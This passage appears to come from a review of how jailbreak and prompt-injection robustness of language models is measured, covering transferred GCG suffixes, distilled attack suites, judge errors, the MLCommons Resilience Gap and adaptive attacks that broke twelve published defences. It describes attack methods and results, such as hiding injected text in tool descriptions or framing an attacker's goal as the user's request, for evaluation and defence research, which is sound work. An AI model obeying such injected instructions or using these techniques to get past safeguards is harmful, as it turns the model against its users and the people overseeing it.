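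*SlotGCG* (2026) presents more favorable results for suffix-style attacks. Its version of GCG also chooses where in the prompt to put the tokens, and the paper reports that strings built on Vicuna 7B transfer strongly across both requests and models.

The best evidence on more recent commercial models comes from prompt injection. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tested AI agents that handle email, bank accounts, travel bookings and workplace chat. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's instruction, such as sending an unauthorised email. They built GCG strings on the small open model Qwen3-4B, some for a single task and others meant to work across many. They then took the strings that had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven other models.

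| Model attacked | Strings built for one task | Strings built for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, where the strings were built | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under 2% | Under 2% |

Strings built for many tasks kept about three quarters of their success on Qwen3-32B, compared with two fifths for strings built for one task. Having to work on many inputs seems to make a string rely less on one model's peculiarities. But that advantage didn't help against GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, both now older models.

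Plain-language attacks can also fail to transfer, even though every model understands the same words. Hofer and colleagues tested such attacks by using an attacking model to write and revise injections. Messages posing as urgent orders from an administrator often beat Qwen3-4B on the first attempt, but GPT-5 mostly ignored such orders and carried on with the user's task. The injections that did beat GPT-5 presented the attacker's goal as part of the user's request. Even when the attacking model could practise on GPT-5, its best many-task injections succeeded only 4.7% of the time, and never in the travel domain, which the search had not used. On Qwen3-4B, similar injections worked almost as well in that domain as elsewhere. Whether an attack is universal across inputs therefore also depends on the model.

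Plain-language jailbreaks have transferred better to weaker targets. *Reasoning as an Attack Surface* (2026) tested one prompt, developed by an automated search on Grok-3, on several models that don't reason step by step before answering, including GPT-3.5 Turbo. It reports success rates of 90% to 100%, with up to ten tries per request. If one success in ten tries was enough, a prompt that worked on 21% of tries would reach 90%.

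FAR.AI's leaderboard shows the same divide among newer models, with many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Together, these results suggest that gibberish suffixes and plain-language attacks both still transfer to weakly defended models, but that neither transfers dependably to the best-defended ones.

### What a universal trigger is worth to a tester

If a trigger built on two open models works on most requests to a new target, the target must share a weakness with those models. The weakness covers more than one subject, so the developer can't fix it by training the model to refuse one more topic. The tester also has good reason to try the same string on the developer's other models and on models trained on the target's answers.

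A failure is much weaker evidence than a success, because no published trigger comes close to working on every vulnerable model. If a known trigger would expose 5% of vulnerable models, its failure lowers the probability that a target is vulnerable from 50% to only 48.7%. The developer may also have blocked that string, which is one reason Meade and colleagues put little weight on their results for closed models.

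A failed transfer attack can be misleading about a model's safety. Triggers from Vicuna and Guanaco did not raise the average attack success rate on Llama 2 7B Chat, but Zou and colleagues had already found a suffix for that model that worked on 84% of new requests. The two results used different judges, but the judges didn't differ by enough to make the model safe. More recently, Wertheizer and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B extra training to resist attacks from other models, after which transferred suffixes worked only 1.1% of the time. An attacking model that could revise plain-language prompts against the defended model still succeeded on 42% of requests, down from 50% before the extra training.

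## Comparing models with the same set of attacks

A suite that cannot prove any model safe might still show which of two models is safer. For many buyers that would be enough, since they have to pick one anyway. A short exam can put students in roughly the right order without covering the whole syllabus, and a suite that misses many weaknesses could do the same for models. The ranking can be trusted if:

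- the prompts are equally fair to every model, so that none faces attacks built on its close relatives or written in a code it can't read;
- the judge makes the same errors, equally often, on every model's answers;
- the order would be the same under other attacks, including the ones real attackers use.

None of these conditions has to hold exactly. A gap as wide as the one FAR.AI found between Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 can remain after correcting for a good deal of unfairness and judge error, but most gaps between models are narrower.

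### Jailbreak Distillation

The strongest automated attacks search for prompts on the target itself. If a tester runs such a search on every model, each model faces different prompts and perhaps a different amount of effort, which makes the scores hard to compare. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, proposed doing the searching in advance on a few small models and then giving every target the same results. Their method has five steps:

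1. Take 200 plain harmful requests from HarmBench.
2. Run four published attack methods on these requests against four small open models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 2 7B), and put all the resulting attack prompts into one pool.
3. Try the prompts on all four models and count how many models each prompt breaks.
4. Keep the 500 prompts with the highest counts, settling ties at random.
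5. Run those 500 prompts, unchanged, on models that played no part in the first four steps.

Zhang and colleagues compared this suite with several others on the 45 possible pairs of ten held-out models. They counted a suite as distinguishing between two models if the 95% confidence intervals of the attack success rates on the two models didn't overlap.

| Prompts | Average ASR | Pairs of models told apart, out of 45 |
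|---|---|---|
| Plain HarmBench requests | 18.4% | 34 |
| 500 prompts drawn at random from the pool | 53.1% | 39 |
| The most successful prompts for each request | 73.3% | 38 |
| The 500 prompts that broke the most small models | 81.8% | 32 |

Turning plain requests into attacks raised the average attack success rate by about 35 percentage points, and choosing among the attacks added another 29. In a further test on 13 held-out models, more than 60% of the selected prompts succeeded against OpenAI's o1. Ten of the 13 had a higher attack success rate than the small models' average, so the prompts weren't specific to the models that produced them.

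Yet the suite with the highest ASR, 81.8%, was the worst of the four at telling models apart, worse even than the plain requests. When most prompts succeed against most models, the scores bunch together near the top. A developer looking for failures would want that suite, but a random draw from the pool was better for ranking these ten models.

### Stable rankings

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether a rebuilt suite would give the same ranking. They measured agreement with *Kendall's tau*. Take every pair of models, and let $C$ be the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and $D$ the number that they put in opposite orders. Then

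$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}.$$

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and near 0 for unrelated ones. With 45 pairs, each swapped pair lowers tau by about 0.044.

| Change to the suite | Pairs swapped, out of 45 | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts instead of 500 | 1 | 0.956 |
| No Llama models used in construction | 3 | 0.867 |
| No Gemma model used in construction | 2 | 0.911 |
| No OLMo model used in construction | 2 | 0.911 |
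| None of the original 500 prompts allowed | 4 | 0.822 |

The mean tau is 0.89, which corresponds to between two and three swapped pairs of models on average. The results also suggest that the suite is fair to relatives of the four small models. Llama 3.1 70B complied with 93.8% of the prompts when smaller models from its family were used to build the suite and 93.6% when they weren't. The same change moved Gemma 2 27B only from fifth safest to fourth.

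However, all of these suites used the same 200 requests, the same four attack methods, the same judge and most of the same small models, so an error from any of these could affect every ranking in the same way. The high tau shows that the procedure gives consistent results, but the experiment doesn't test whether real attackers, who use other methods and change their prompts when they fail, would produce the same ranking. The model ranked safest, a version of Llama 3 8B with an added defence, complied with only 7.0% of the prompts, but attackers who adapted to that defence have succeeded far more often.

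### The same attack in a different place

Even a small change to an attack can change how models rank. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested prompt injection on 13 models acting as agents, using software tools to carry out a user's task. The attacker controlled one of each agent's tools. Half of the tests put the hostile text in the tool's output, as most benchmarks do, and the other half put the same text in the description that tells the agent what the tool is for. The tasks, the tools and the definition of success stayed the same.

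With the text in the output, the attack succeeded 8.8% of the time on Gemini 3 Flash and 54.9% on GPT-4.1. With the text in the description, it succeeded 74.6% of the time on Gemini 3 Flash and 6.8% on GPT-4.1. A buyer who saw only one set of results would have been confident about the choice and might have chosen badly. Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 changed order between the two placements, a Kendall's tau of only about 0.1.

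Sakib and colleagues also found that a model's weak spot was fairly predictable. When they predicted from three types of task which location was riskier for a model, they were right on a fourth type 76.9% of the time. Testing both locations would fix this problem, but an attacker may know of locations the tester hasn't thought of.

Other changes to the attacks seem to disrupt model rankings less. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) compared the ranking from its agent security benchmark with rankings based on different attacks. The rank correlation was 0.75 with variants of the original attacks and 0.57 with re-adapted attacks. About one in ten random rankings would have a correlation of at least 0.57 with the original.

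Disagreement between whole benchmarks is harder to interpret. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared how four benchmarks ranked twelve models and found that the rankings agreed no more than random orderings would. But the benchmarks covered different risks, including obeying a harmful user, obeying injected instructions, and misbehaving to reach a goal. A model can handle one risk well and another badly, so all four rankings could be correct. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) ran five safety suites on 26 small models and found that a model near the top on one could rank much lower on another. These results are a good reason to distrust any single ranking of models by "safety". Sakib and colleagues' result is more worrying because both the risk and the text were the same.

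The number of attempts matters too. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) found that the attack method with the higher success rate on a single try can fall behind when an attacker makes many tries, because success rates grow at different speeds. The same could happen with models. Suppose every prompt in a suite has a 2% chance of breaking model A on each try, while 5% of the prompts always break model B and the rest never do. On one try, A looks safer, with an ASR of 2% against 5%. After 100 independent tries per prompt, B's ASR is still 5%, but A's has risen to

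$$1-0.98^{100}\approx 87\%.$$

### When the judge favours one model

Using the same judge for every model sounds fair, but it only helps if the judge is equally accurate on all of them. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate of the attacks on a model, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The ASR that the tester should expect to see is

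$$t\alpha+f(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give a hypothetical example of two equally safe systems, on each of which 50% of attacks truly succeed. On the first system, the judge correctly identifies 76% of the successes and counts 16% of the failures as successes, which gives an ASR of 46%. On the second, those rates are 90% and 30%, which gives an ASR of 60%. The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge's errors, and reporting its overall accuracy for each system wouldn't reveal the problem, because it is about 80% on both. They recommend measuring both kinds of error separately for every target, which few jailbreak studies do.

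Real judges' accuracy does vary between models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with human labels of 6,642 responses from four open models under five kinds of attack. Accuracy depended on the combination of attack and model. On sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the HarmBench judge correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to direct requests and 58% of Gemma 27B's, where guessing would have scored 50%. These figures understate the judges' accuracy in ordinary use, because people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful. That left out the many plain refusals, which are easy to classify. It also means the study can't show how many harmful answers that first judge missed.

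The wording of the judge's instructions matters as well. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) collected six models' answers to 400 HarmBench requests, with no jailbreak, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge them under 12 sets of instructions that were worded differently but used the same definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful answers ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the wording, while GPT-4.1's varied by only 2.1 points. A stricter wording therefore doesn't raise every model's score by the same amount.

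The ranking was more stable than the rates. The mean tau between wordings was 0.89, by coincidence the same as for the rebuilt suites, and DeepSeek V3 ranked as the least safe model and MiniMax M2 as the safest almost every time. The models in between often swapped places. Under one wording, GLM-5 had a harmful rate of 7.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 5.8%, but under another the rates were 15.0% and 16.8%. When the judge model varied along with the wording, the mean tau fell to 0.74. An average tau can hide these swaps because the easy pairs at the extremes pull it up, so a high average may not help a buyer choosing between two similar models.

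### The MLCommons benchmark and the Resilience Gap

The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, published in October 2026, deals with one source of unfairness by comparing each model with itself. Maple and colleagues judged each model's answers to the plain and attacked versions of every request by the same standard, which gives the Resilience Gap:

$$\text{Resilience Gap}=\text{safe share}_{\text{plain}}-\text{safe share}_{\text{attacked}}.$$

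A gap of 10 points means the attacks made unsafe answers 10 points more common. Because the requests are paired, unsafe answers that a model gives even without an attack don't count as successes for the attack. The gap alone is therefore a poor measure of how safe a model is. A model that gives unsafe answers to 60% of requests with or without an attack has a gap of zero. So MLCommons bases its grades on the unsafe rate under attack and reports the gap alongside them.

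The team chose from the most downloaded open-weight chat models that one hosting service offered, going down the list and taking at most one per company in each of two size classes. Ten qualified, but two became unavailable when the host changed its offering. The team tested the remaining eight on 264 requests, 24 in each of eleven hazard categories such as violent crime, hate and privacy. It built twelve attacks but scored only eleven because the judge couldn't handle one properly.

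Across all eight systems, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 points. In an earlier version of the benchmark, the gap for text models was 19.8 points, but that version used different models, requests, attacks and judges, so the smaller gap isn't evidence of progress.

The average gap doesn't describe a typical system either. The three smallest models had a mean gap of about 21 points, so if all eight systems count equally, the five larger ones must have had a mean gap of roughly zero.

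Attacks raised the rate of unsafe answers most for the hazards where it was lowest on plain requests. The rate rose from 1.56% (three of 192 answers) to 16.67% for violent crime, and from 3.65% to 17.85% for indiscriminate weapons. Sexual content had the highest rate on plain requests, and its rate fell slightly under attack, from 20.31% to 17.67%. The hazards therefore rank very differently on plain requests than under attack.

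The type of attack mattered even more. Role-play and templates produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, and attacks that ask for the answer in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. Encodings, direct orders to ignore the rules, and small changes to the wording each did so between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time. A suite with more role-play and fewer encodings would have given a higher overall rate and might have ranked the models differently.

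### Models that did better under attack

Three of the larger systems, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps. They gave fewer unsafe answers when the requests came wrapped in attacks. Maple and colleagues offer several explanations and say that their results can't settle which is right:

- The model recognised the jailbreak and refused because of it.
- The model failed to decode or follow the altered request, and so produced something harmless.
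- The model gave a harmful answer in a disguised form, and the judge failed to decode it.

Small models seem more likely than three large recent ones to be unable to read a cipher, and the small models were the ones with big positive gaps. Recognition of the jailbreak is probably a better explanation. It would also fit HarmBench's old result for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which complied with a third of bare requests but almost never with the same requests inside well-known templates. A tester could check by putting harmless requests inside the same attacks. A model that refuses to give a soup recipe only when the request arrives in a jailbreak template is reacting to the template. Such a model is safer against that template but perhaps not against a new one.

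The judge could also have produced a negative gap, though only if its errors differed between plain and attacked requests. If the error rates are the same in both conditions, the formula for expected ASR gives

$$\text{measured gap}=(t-f)\times\text{true gap}.$$

As long as the judge flags real successes more often than failures, $t-f$ is positive, so equal errors can shrink a positive gap but can't make it negative. Errors that differ between the two conditions can reverse its sign. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are truly unsafe in both conditions and the judge catches them all, but it also wrongly flags 10% of the safe answers to plain requests and only 5% of the safe answers to attacked ones. The measured gap is then about −5 points, although the attacks had no effect.

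This judge's error rates probably vary from one set of answers to another. When Maple and colleagues checked it on human-labelled answers, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. With those error rates, even a perfectly safe model would have a measured unsafe rate of 37.9%. The benchmark's overall rates were 11.08% and 18.65%, so the judge must have behaved quite differently there, most likely by raising far fewer false alarms. The answers used for the check came from only 15 requests and may have been unusually hard to judge. But if the error rates can change that much between two sets of answers, we can't assume they are the same for DeepSeek and Gemma.

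The grades divide each model's unsafe rate by that of a reference model, which is meant to cancel some of this error. But shared false alarms don't cancel in a ratio. Suppose the true rates are 2% for one model and 20% for the reference, and the judge flags 84% of unsafe answers and 10% of safe ones. The measured rates are then about 11.5% and 24.8%, which keeps the models in the right order but makes a model that is ten times safer than the reference look only about twice as safe.

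Chance may also contribute to the smaller gaps. Each system answered 264 plain requests. At an unsafe rate of 11%, the margin of error on that rate alone is nearly 4 points either way, if the answers are independent. The 3.3-point gap for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B could easily be noise.

The results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro show how much the choice of attack suite can matter. In FAR.AI's stress test, the model refused every plain request, but an old jailbreak worked on it. In the MLCommons test, it gave more unsafe answers to plain requests than to requests with attacks applied. Both results may be accurate, since the tests used different requests, judges and attacks. Someone who read only the MLCommons result would badly underestimate what a single well-chosen jailbreak could do.

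### Results that MLCommons withheld

MLCommons published an overall result for each system and a result for each hazard pooled across systems, but not each system's result on each hazard. A buyer choosing a model for a children's homework service therefore can't look up how a particular system did on sexual content.

One reason is that an attacker could use a table of results to find and download the open model that gives the most help with weapons, and developers can't recall a model once its weights are public. Maple and colleagues treated every disclosure as irreversible and judged it by the worst harm that could realistically follow. For indiscriminate weapons, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than the pooled figure. Child-safety experts gave the opposite advice about child sexual exploitation. They said results for each system would help the organisations that respond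 to it, and MLCommons expects to publish those results in a later version.

The other reason is that MLCommons decided to publish results this sensitive only with margins of error, and it couldn't calculate reliable ones. The judge's error rates were above the team's target, and the judge gives only a yes or no, with no measure of confidence. Each system also answered only 24 plain requests per hazard, so one answer changes the unsafe-answer rate by more than 4 percentage points. By the rule of three, even a system with no unsafe answers out of 24 could have a true rate of about 12%.

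### Averages that hide weak protection

If a suite covers several kinds of request, its ASR is an average weighted by how many prompts of each kind the makers happened to include. Suppose attacks succeed on model A 5% of the time for one kind of request and 45% for another, while model B's rate is 20% for both. If four fifths of the suite is of the first kind, A scores 13% and B scores 20%, so A looks safer. With equal numbers of each kind, the same models score 25% and 20%, so B looks safer.

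*Safety Is Not Universal* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, 2026) breaks down one common category, hate speech, by the group targeted. Its benchmark, MiJaBench, has 43,961 jailbreak prompts in English and Portuguese, each meant to get a model to write hateful text about one of 16 minority groups. A large language model wrote each prompt by combining a hateful statement, a fictional setting and one of four jailbreak strategies. Every group got about 2,000 prompts per language, with the same strategies. Brito and colleagues ran all the prompts on 14 models and calculated the *defence rate*, the share of attacks that failed.

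Within a single model, the defence rate differed by up to 42% between groups. The Chinese model Qwen3-32B stopped only 16% of the English attacks on average. It stopped 31% of attacks on Black people, but only 7% or 8% of attacks on people with mental or physical disabilities. Most benchmarks would report a single figure for hate speech, which would not show that the model stopped attacks on some groups about a quarter as often as attacks on others.

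A model that stops more attacks on average can also vary more between groups. The smallest Qwen model stopped only 2% of attacks, so its results were about equally poor for every group. The 32B Qwen model stopped eight times as many, but the standard deviation between groups rose from 0.4 to 6.2 points. Size doesn't explain everything, since Llama 3.2 1B stopped 36% of attacks with about the same standard deviation as the 32B Qwen model.

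These differences are larger than sampling noise would explain. When Brito and colleagues resampled the prompts, the defence rates for individual groups moved by no more than about 2.5 points either way. But the differences may not measure protection alone, because the hateful statements came from existing collections and varied from group to group. Some were much milder than others, and one about Asian people says only that they are usually short. A model might let more attacks through for one group because the text it received was less obviously hateful. Changing only the name of the group in otherwise identical prompts would separate this effect from a real difference in protection, although some statements would then stop making sense. The broad pattern recurred in Portuguese, where the statements came from a different collection. Of the groups present in both languages, Black people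 were again the best protected and disabled people the worst. That makes a quirk of one collection a less likely explanation, but both collections could share the same bias.

A tester who wants to report the worst-protected group as well as the average needs enough prompts for every group. With 2,000 prompts, the margin of error on a defence rate of 8% is a little over 1 percentage point either way. With 24 prompts, as in each MLCommons category, it would be about 11 points, which is too wide to distinguish Qwen3-32B's defence rate for disabled people from its overall average.

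## Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Anyone who deploys a model must choose its defences before attackers can study them. Attackers then read the refusals, work out what the defences react to, and write prompts that avoid it. A tester who finished a suite before the defences existed could have included those prompts only by luck. This is the main argument against certifying a model with a fixed suite, because how badly a model can fail depends on its best attackers, who can adapt to its defences.

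Suppose a company's filter blocks every prompt that contains the word "pretend", and a suite consists of 500 role-plays that all begin "Pretend that". The suite's ASR is 0%. An attacker who switches to "Imagine that" after two refusals gets past the filter in about a minute.

More generally, let $u(D,a)$ be the probability that attack $a$ succeeds against defence $D$. Let $S$ be the suite and $A$ the set of all attacks that someone could write, including those in $S$. Then

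$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{a\in S}u(D,a)\;\le\;\max_{a\in A}u(D,a).$$

The left side is the suite's ASR and the right side is the success rate of the best attack, so the ASR is only a lower bound on that rate. The filter in the example reduces the left side to zero and leaves the right side almost unchanged. Testers who adapt their attacks can also miss the best one, so their result is only a lower bound too. But it should usually be closer to the best attack's success rate, because they search among attacks that suit the defence.

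Researchers working on image classifiers ran into this problem years ago. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) recount in *The Attacker Moves Second* that Athalye and colleagues (2018), Tramèr and colleagues (2020) and others kept breaking newly published defences, usually with variants of simple, known attacks. Researchers learned that an evaluation isn't convincing unless the attackers designed their attacks for the defence being tested. This advice was fairly easy to follow with images, because a short program could find attacks better than any person could. Effective attacks are harder to find for text. GCG makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 queries, to tune one short suffix. Nasr and colleagues say that needing so many queries is why language model researchers tend to test new defences on lists of old prompts.

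### Twelve defences

Nasr and 13 colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using whichever method they thought most likely to work against each one. The papers introducing most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

Each of their automated attacks repeatedly proposes prompts, scores the results, and keeps and revises the best prompts. In the search version, a language model reads a selection of past attempts with their results and writes eight new ones, while another model grades each result from 1 to 10. In the reinforcement-learning version, the team trained the attacking model on the scores and also gave it the methods section of the paper describing the defence.

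| Defences | What they do | ASR under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Add instructions to the prompt | Above 95% |
| StruQ, MetaSecAlign, Circuit Breakers | Train the model on attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter out suspicious text | 90% or more |
| PIGuard | Filters out suspicious text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 95% |

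The twelfth defence, Data Sentinel, needed a different measure. The attackers made the model do their task instead of the user's, and it did so about as accurately as a model with no defence. The benchmarks differed between defences, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. The rates also depend on the model behind the defence. With GPT-5 Mini, the search attack succeeded 47% to 81% of the time, depending on the defence.

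An attacker that learns from a judge's scores can learn to fool the judge. In one test, the attacking model raised its score by repeating a phrase until the target echoed it. The echo was not evidence about the defence, so Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand.

MetaSecAlign is the clearest example of how far a fixed test can mislead. It is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with extra training to ignore injected instructions. Its makers reported an ASR of 2% on the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that handle tasks such as email and travel bookings. The search attack reached 96%. Nasr and colleagues also tested Llama 3.3 70B without the extra training, and found that the training cut the ASR of AgentDojo's standard template from 35% to 5%, but that of the search attack only from 100% to 96%. The training did slow the attacker a little, raising the number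 of queries the search typically needed to find a working attack from 14 to 37.

The same experiments show roughly how well a clean record against a fixed attack predicts resistance to an attacker who adapts. Nasr and colleagues ran both the standard template and the search attack on 32 combinations of model and defence, including some with no defence. The template never worked on 12 of the 32, but the search attack succeeded on all 12, in 47% to 89% of cases. The team's AgentDojo sample had 80 cases, and by the rule of three, 80 clean tries put an upper bound of about 4% on the template's success rate. That bound may well have been correct for the template, but it was useless as a guide to what an attacker could do. However, a single template is a very small test suite, and a varied one would probably have succeeded against at least a few of the 12.

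Fixed tests can also hide real differences between defences. For GPT-5 Mini, the template's ASR was 0% both with no defence and with each of the seven defences the team tried. The search attack succeeded 75% of the time with no defence and 47% of the time with Spotlighting, so a tester with only the template would have missed Spotlighting's benefit.

MELON's results separate two advantages of adaptive attackers, who can read the target's responses and may also know how the defence works. MELON runs an agent normally, then runs it again with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent takes the same action both times, injected text probably caused it. On Llama 3.3 70B protected by MELON, the template succeeded 23% of the time. A search attack designed without any knowledge of MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and one given a full description of it succeeded 95% of the time.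 Most of the gain came from reading responses, so keeping a defence secret would protect a company less than it might hope.

Human attackers, as a group, did even better. Nasr and colleagues held a contest with more than 500 participants and \$20,000 in prizes. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack faced, the search broke 69% within 800 queries, while the participants together broke all 29. This comparison favors the people because it sets one run of a program against the combined results of many attackers. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

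These results don't show that every defence fails, because the 12 defences were not a random sample and the team left out systems that plan all of an agent's actions before reading any untrusted text. Injected text can't change a plan that already exists, so the attacks would have been certain to fail in most scenarios, but such systems suit fewer tasks. The search attack also had access to each filter's confidence score for whether a prompt was hostile, which outsiders usually can't see.

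### One defence at 7% and at 100%

Circuit breakers have been tested against both fixed and adaptive attacks. This defence trains a model to divert its internal state when it starts to represent something harmful. *Jailbreak Distillation*, which used a fixed suite of attacks, ranked a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers as the safest of ten models, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 7.0%. Nasr and colleagues, who used adaptive attacks, later reported an ASR of 100% for circuit breakers. Both took their requests from HarmBench.

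These two numbers may not describe the same model. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced the defence and applied it to Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Nasr and colleagues report their 100% for the defence without naming a model. However, Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, attacked both released models and reached 100% on each.

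| Test | Model with circuit breakers | Attack | Tries per request | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Ready-made text prompts | About 3 | 7.0% of prompts |
| Schwinn and Geisler | Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B | Tuned numbers in place of words | 20 | 100% of requests |
| Nasr and colleagues | Not specified with the result | Text from an attacker trained on the results | About 160 | 100% of requests |

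The tests differ in the number of tries as well as in whether the attacker adapted. If each try had an independent 7% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 160 tries would be $1-0.93^{160}$, which is more than 99.99%. In principle, repetition alone could explain the whole difference in results.

Another experiment makes that unlikely. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) describes a program that generates gibberish suffixes, which its makers had tuned on Llama 2 7B Chat without circuit breakers. When they added circuit breakers to the model and tried 200 suffixes on each request, the suffixes worked on 10 of 520 requests, or 1.9%. Since attacks made for the undefended model rarely worked even with 200 tries, the later attackers probably succeeded because they used the defended model's own responses. This isn't proof, because the base model was different and plain-language attacks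 might have done better than gibberish.

Schwinn and Geisler's attack needs the model's weights, and they call it unrealistically strong for judging proprietary models. It also reached 100% success on Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral models without circuit breakers. An attack that succeeds against every model can't show whether a defence helps against weaker attackers. The Llama model with circuit breakers may still have been the safest of the ten against people who copy jailbreaks from the internet.

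The makers of circuit breakers had tried the same kind of attack, and it succeeded only 9.6% of the time on the Llama model. Schwinn and Geisler raised the rate to 51.7% by changing the optimiser and the starting text, then to 100% by also checking 20 answers per request instead of one. They didn't tune any settings. A tester can therefore run an adaptive attack and still badly underestimate what a better attacker would achieve, especially if the tester also built the defence.

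### Smaller gaps

Other comparisons have found much smaller differences. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* compares the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive attack on each of seven existing defences against prompt injection. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones, a gap of 20.1 percentage points. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 points.

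Even these gaps may be too large. The researchers ran the adaptive attacks only on 40 cases picked for being vulnerable. With 40 cases, the margin of error on a rate of 40% is about 15 points either way, and picking the best of six adaptive attacks tends to select one whose rate was high by chance. It is less clear why the adaptive rates were so far below those of Nasr and colleagues, but small models may often fail to follow an attacker's instructions because they are bad at the task.

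The paper's own defence did far better under the same six adaptive attacks. On average, they succeeded 2.92% of the time on one model and 3.75% on the other (7 and 9 successes in 240 tries). This is good evidence that the defence resists those six attacks, but outsiders who set out to break it might find a different attack that works, as they did for circuit breakers.

Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, found that adaptation can also change which model looks safer. They took software designed to improve prompts for ordinary tasks and set it to make the answers more dangerous instead. The software rewrote the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, so the attacker here is an application developer, not an ordinary chatbot user. A judge rated each answer from 0 (safe) to 1 (actively dangerous).

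| Model | Average danger before | Average danger after the most effective optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.09 | 0.79 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Before optimisation, Qwen3 8B looked nearly as safe as Claude and much safer than Gemini. Afterwards, it was about as dangerous as Gemini. These comparisons use average ratings rather than success rates, so they can't be compared directly with the other gaps.

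### What knowing the model is worth

An attacker can adapt without writing anything new, by picking the best ready-made attack for each model. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) tried to measure how much this helps. They used records of five models acting as agents, each of which had loaded an instruction file with a hidden order to leak data. The files followed six published templates. Bhatti and Vaddina had simulated attackers choose templates using half of the records, then scored the choices on the other half.

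| Attacker | How it chooses a template | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Uses one set template | 70.3% |
| Generic | Picks the template that works best across all five models | 70.2% |
| Targeted | Knows which model it faces and picks the best template for it | 80.6% |

The generic attacker gained nothing, but it had little room to improve because the fixed attacker already used the most successful template in the collection. The targeted attacker's advantage of about 10 points is uncertain. The records for different templates came from different settings, and the gain shrank to 3.8 or 1.3 points when Bhatti and Vaddina first tried to match the settings. It also depended on how they weighted the settings. The gain varied by model too, with the ASR rising from 53.9% to 95.7% on GPT-5.4 mini but falling slightly on GPT-4o.

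The effect on detection held up better. GPT-5.4 showed signs of having noticed the injection in 22.6% of matched runs under the fixed template, but in only 3.0% under the template the targeted attacker chose. A company relying on the model to warn it of attacks would have received far fewer warnings, even though the attacker had only changed the template.

On this evidence, knowing the target helps an attacker little if they can only pick from a short list of attacks. The attackers in Nasr and colleagues' study gained far more because they could write new attacks in response to what they saw.

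### Recent Claude models

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026), of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence in Turin, compared fixed and adaptive attacks on three recent Anthropic models. The paper is the full version of the study that found even the best models breakable under sustained pressure. Franco's laboratory ran the tests on 7,826 harmful requests with its own open-source toolkit, HackAgent. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

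| Attack | Does the attacker read the target's answers? | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six templates and encodings | No | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
| One-shot persuasion | No | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated rewriting (PAIR) | Yes | 7.66% | 4.70% (partial run) | Not run |
| Tree search (TAP) | Yes | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

On Opus 4.8, tree search broke at least eight times as many requests as the templates did. The table exaggerates the difference, showing a success rate 50 times as high, because Franco sent every request through all six templates and counted six attempts, but counted a whole tree search as one. The templates produced 80 successes, so they broke at most 80 of the 7,826 requests, or 1.0%, while tree search broke 667. On Fable 5, tree search broke at least 23 times as many requests as the templates did.

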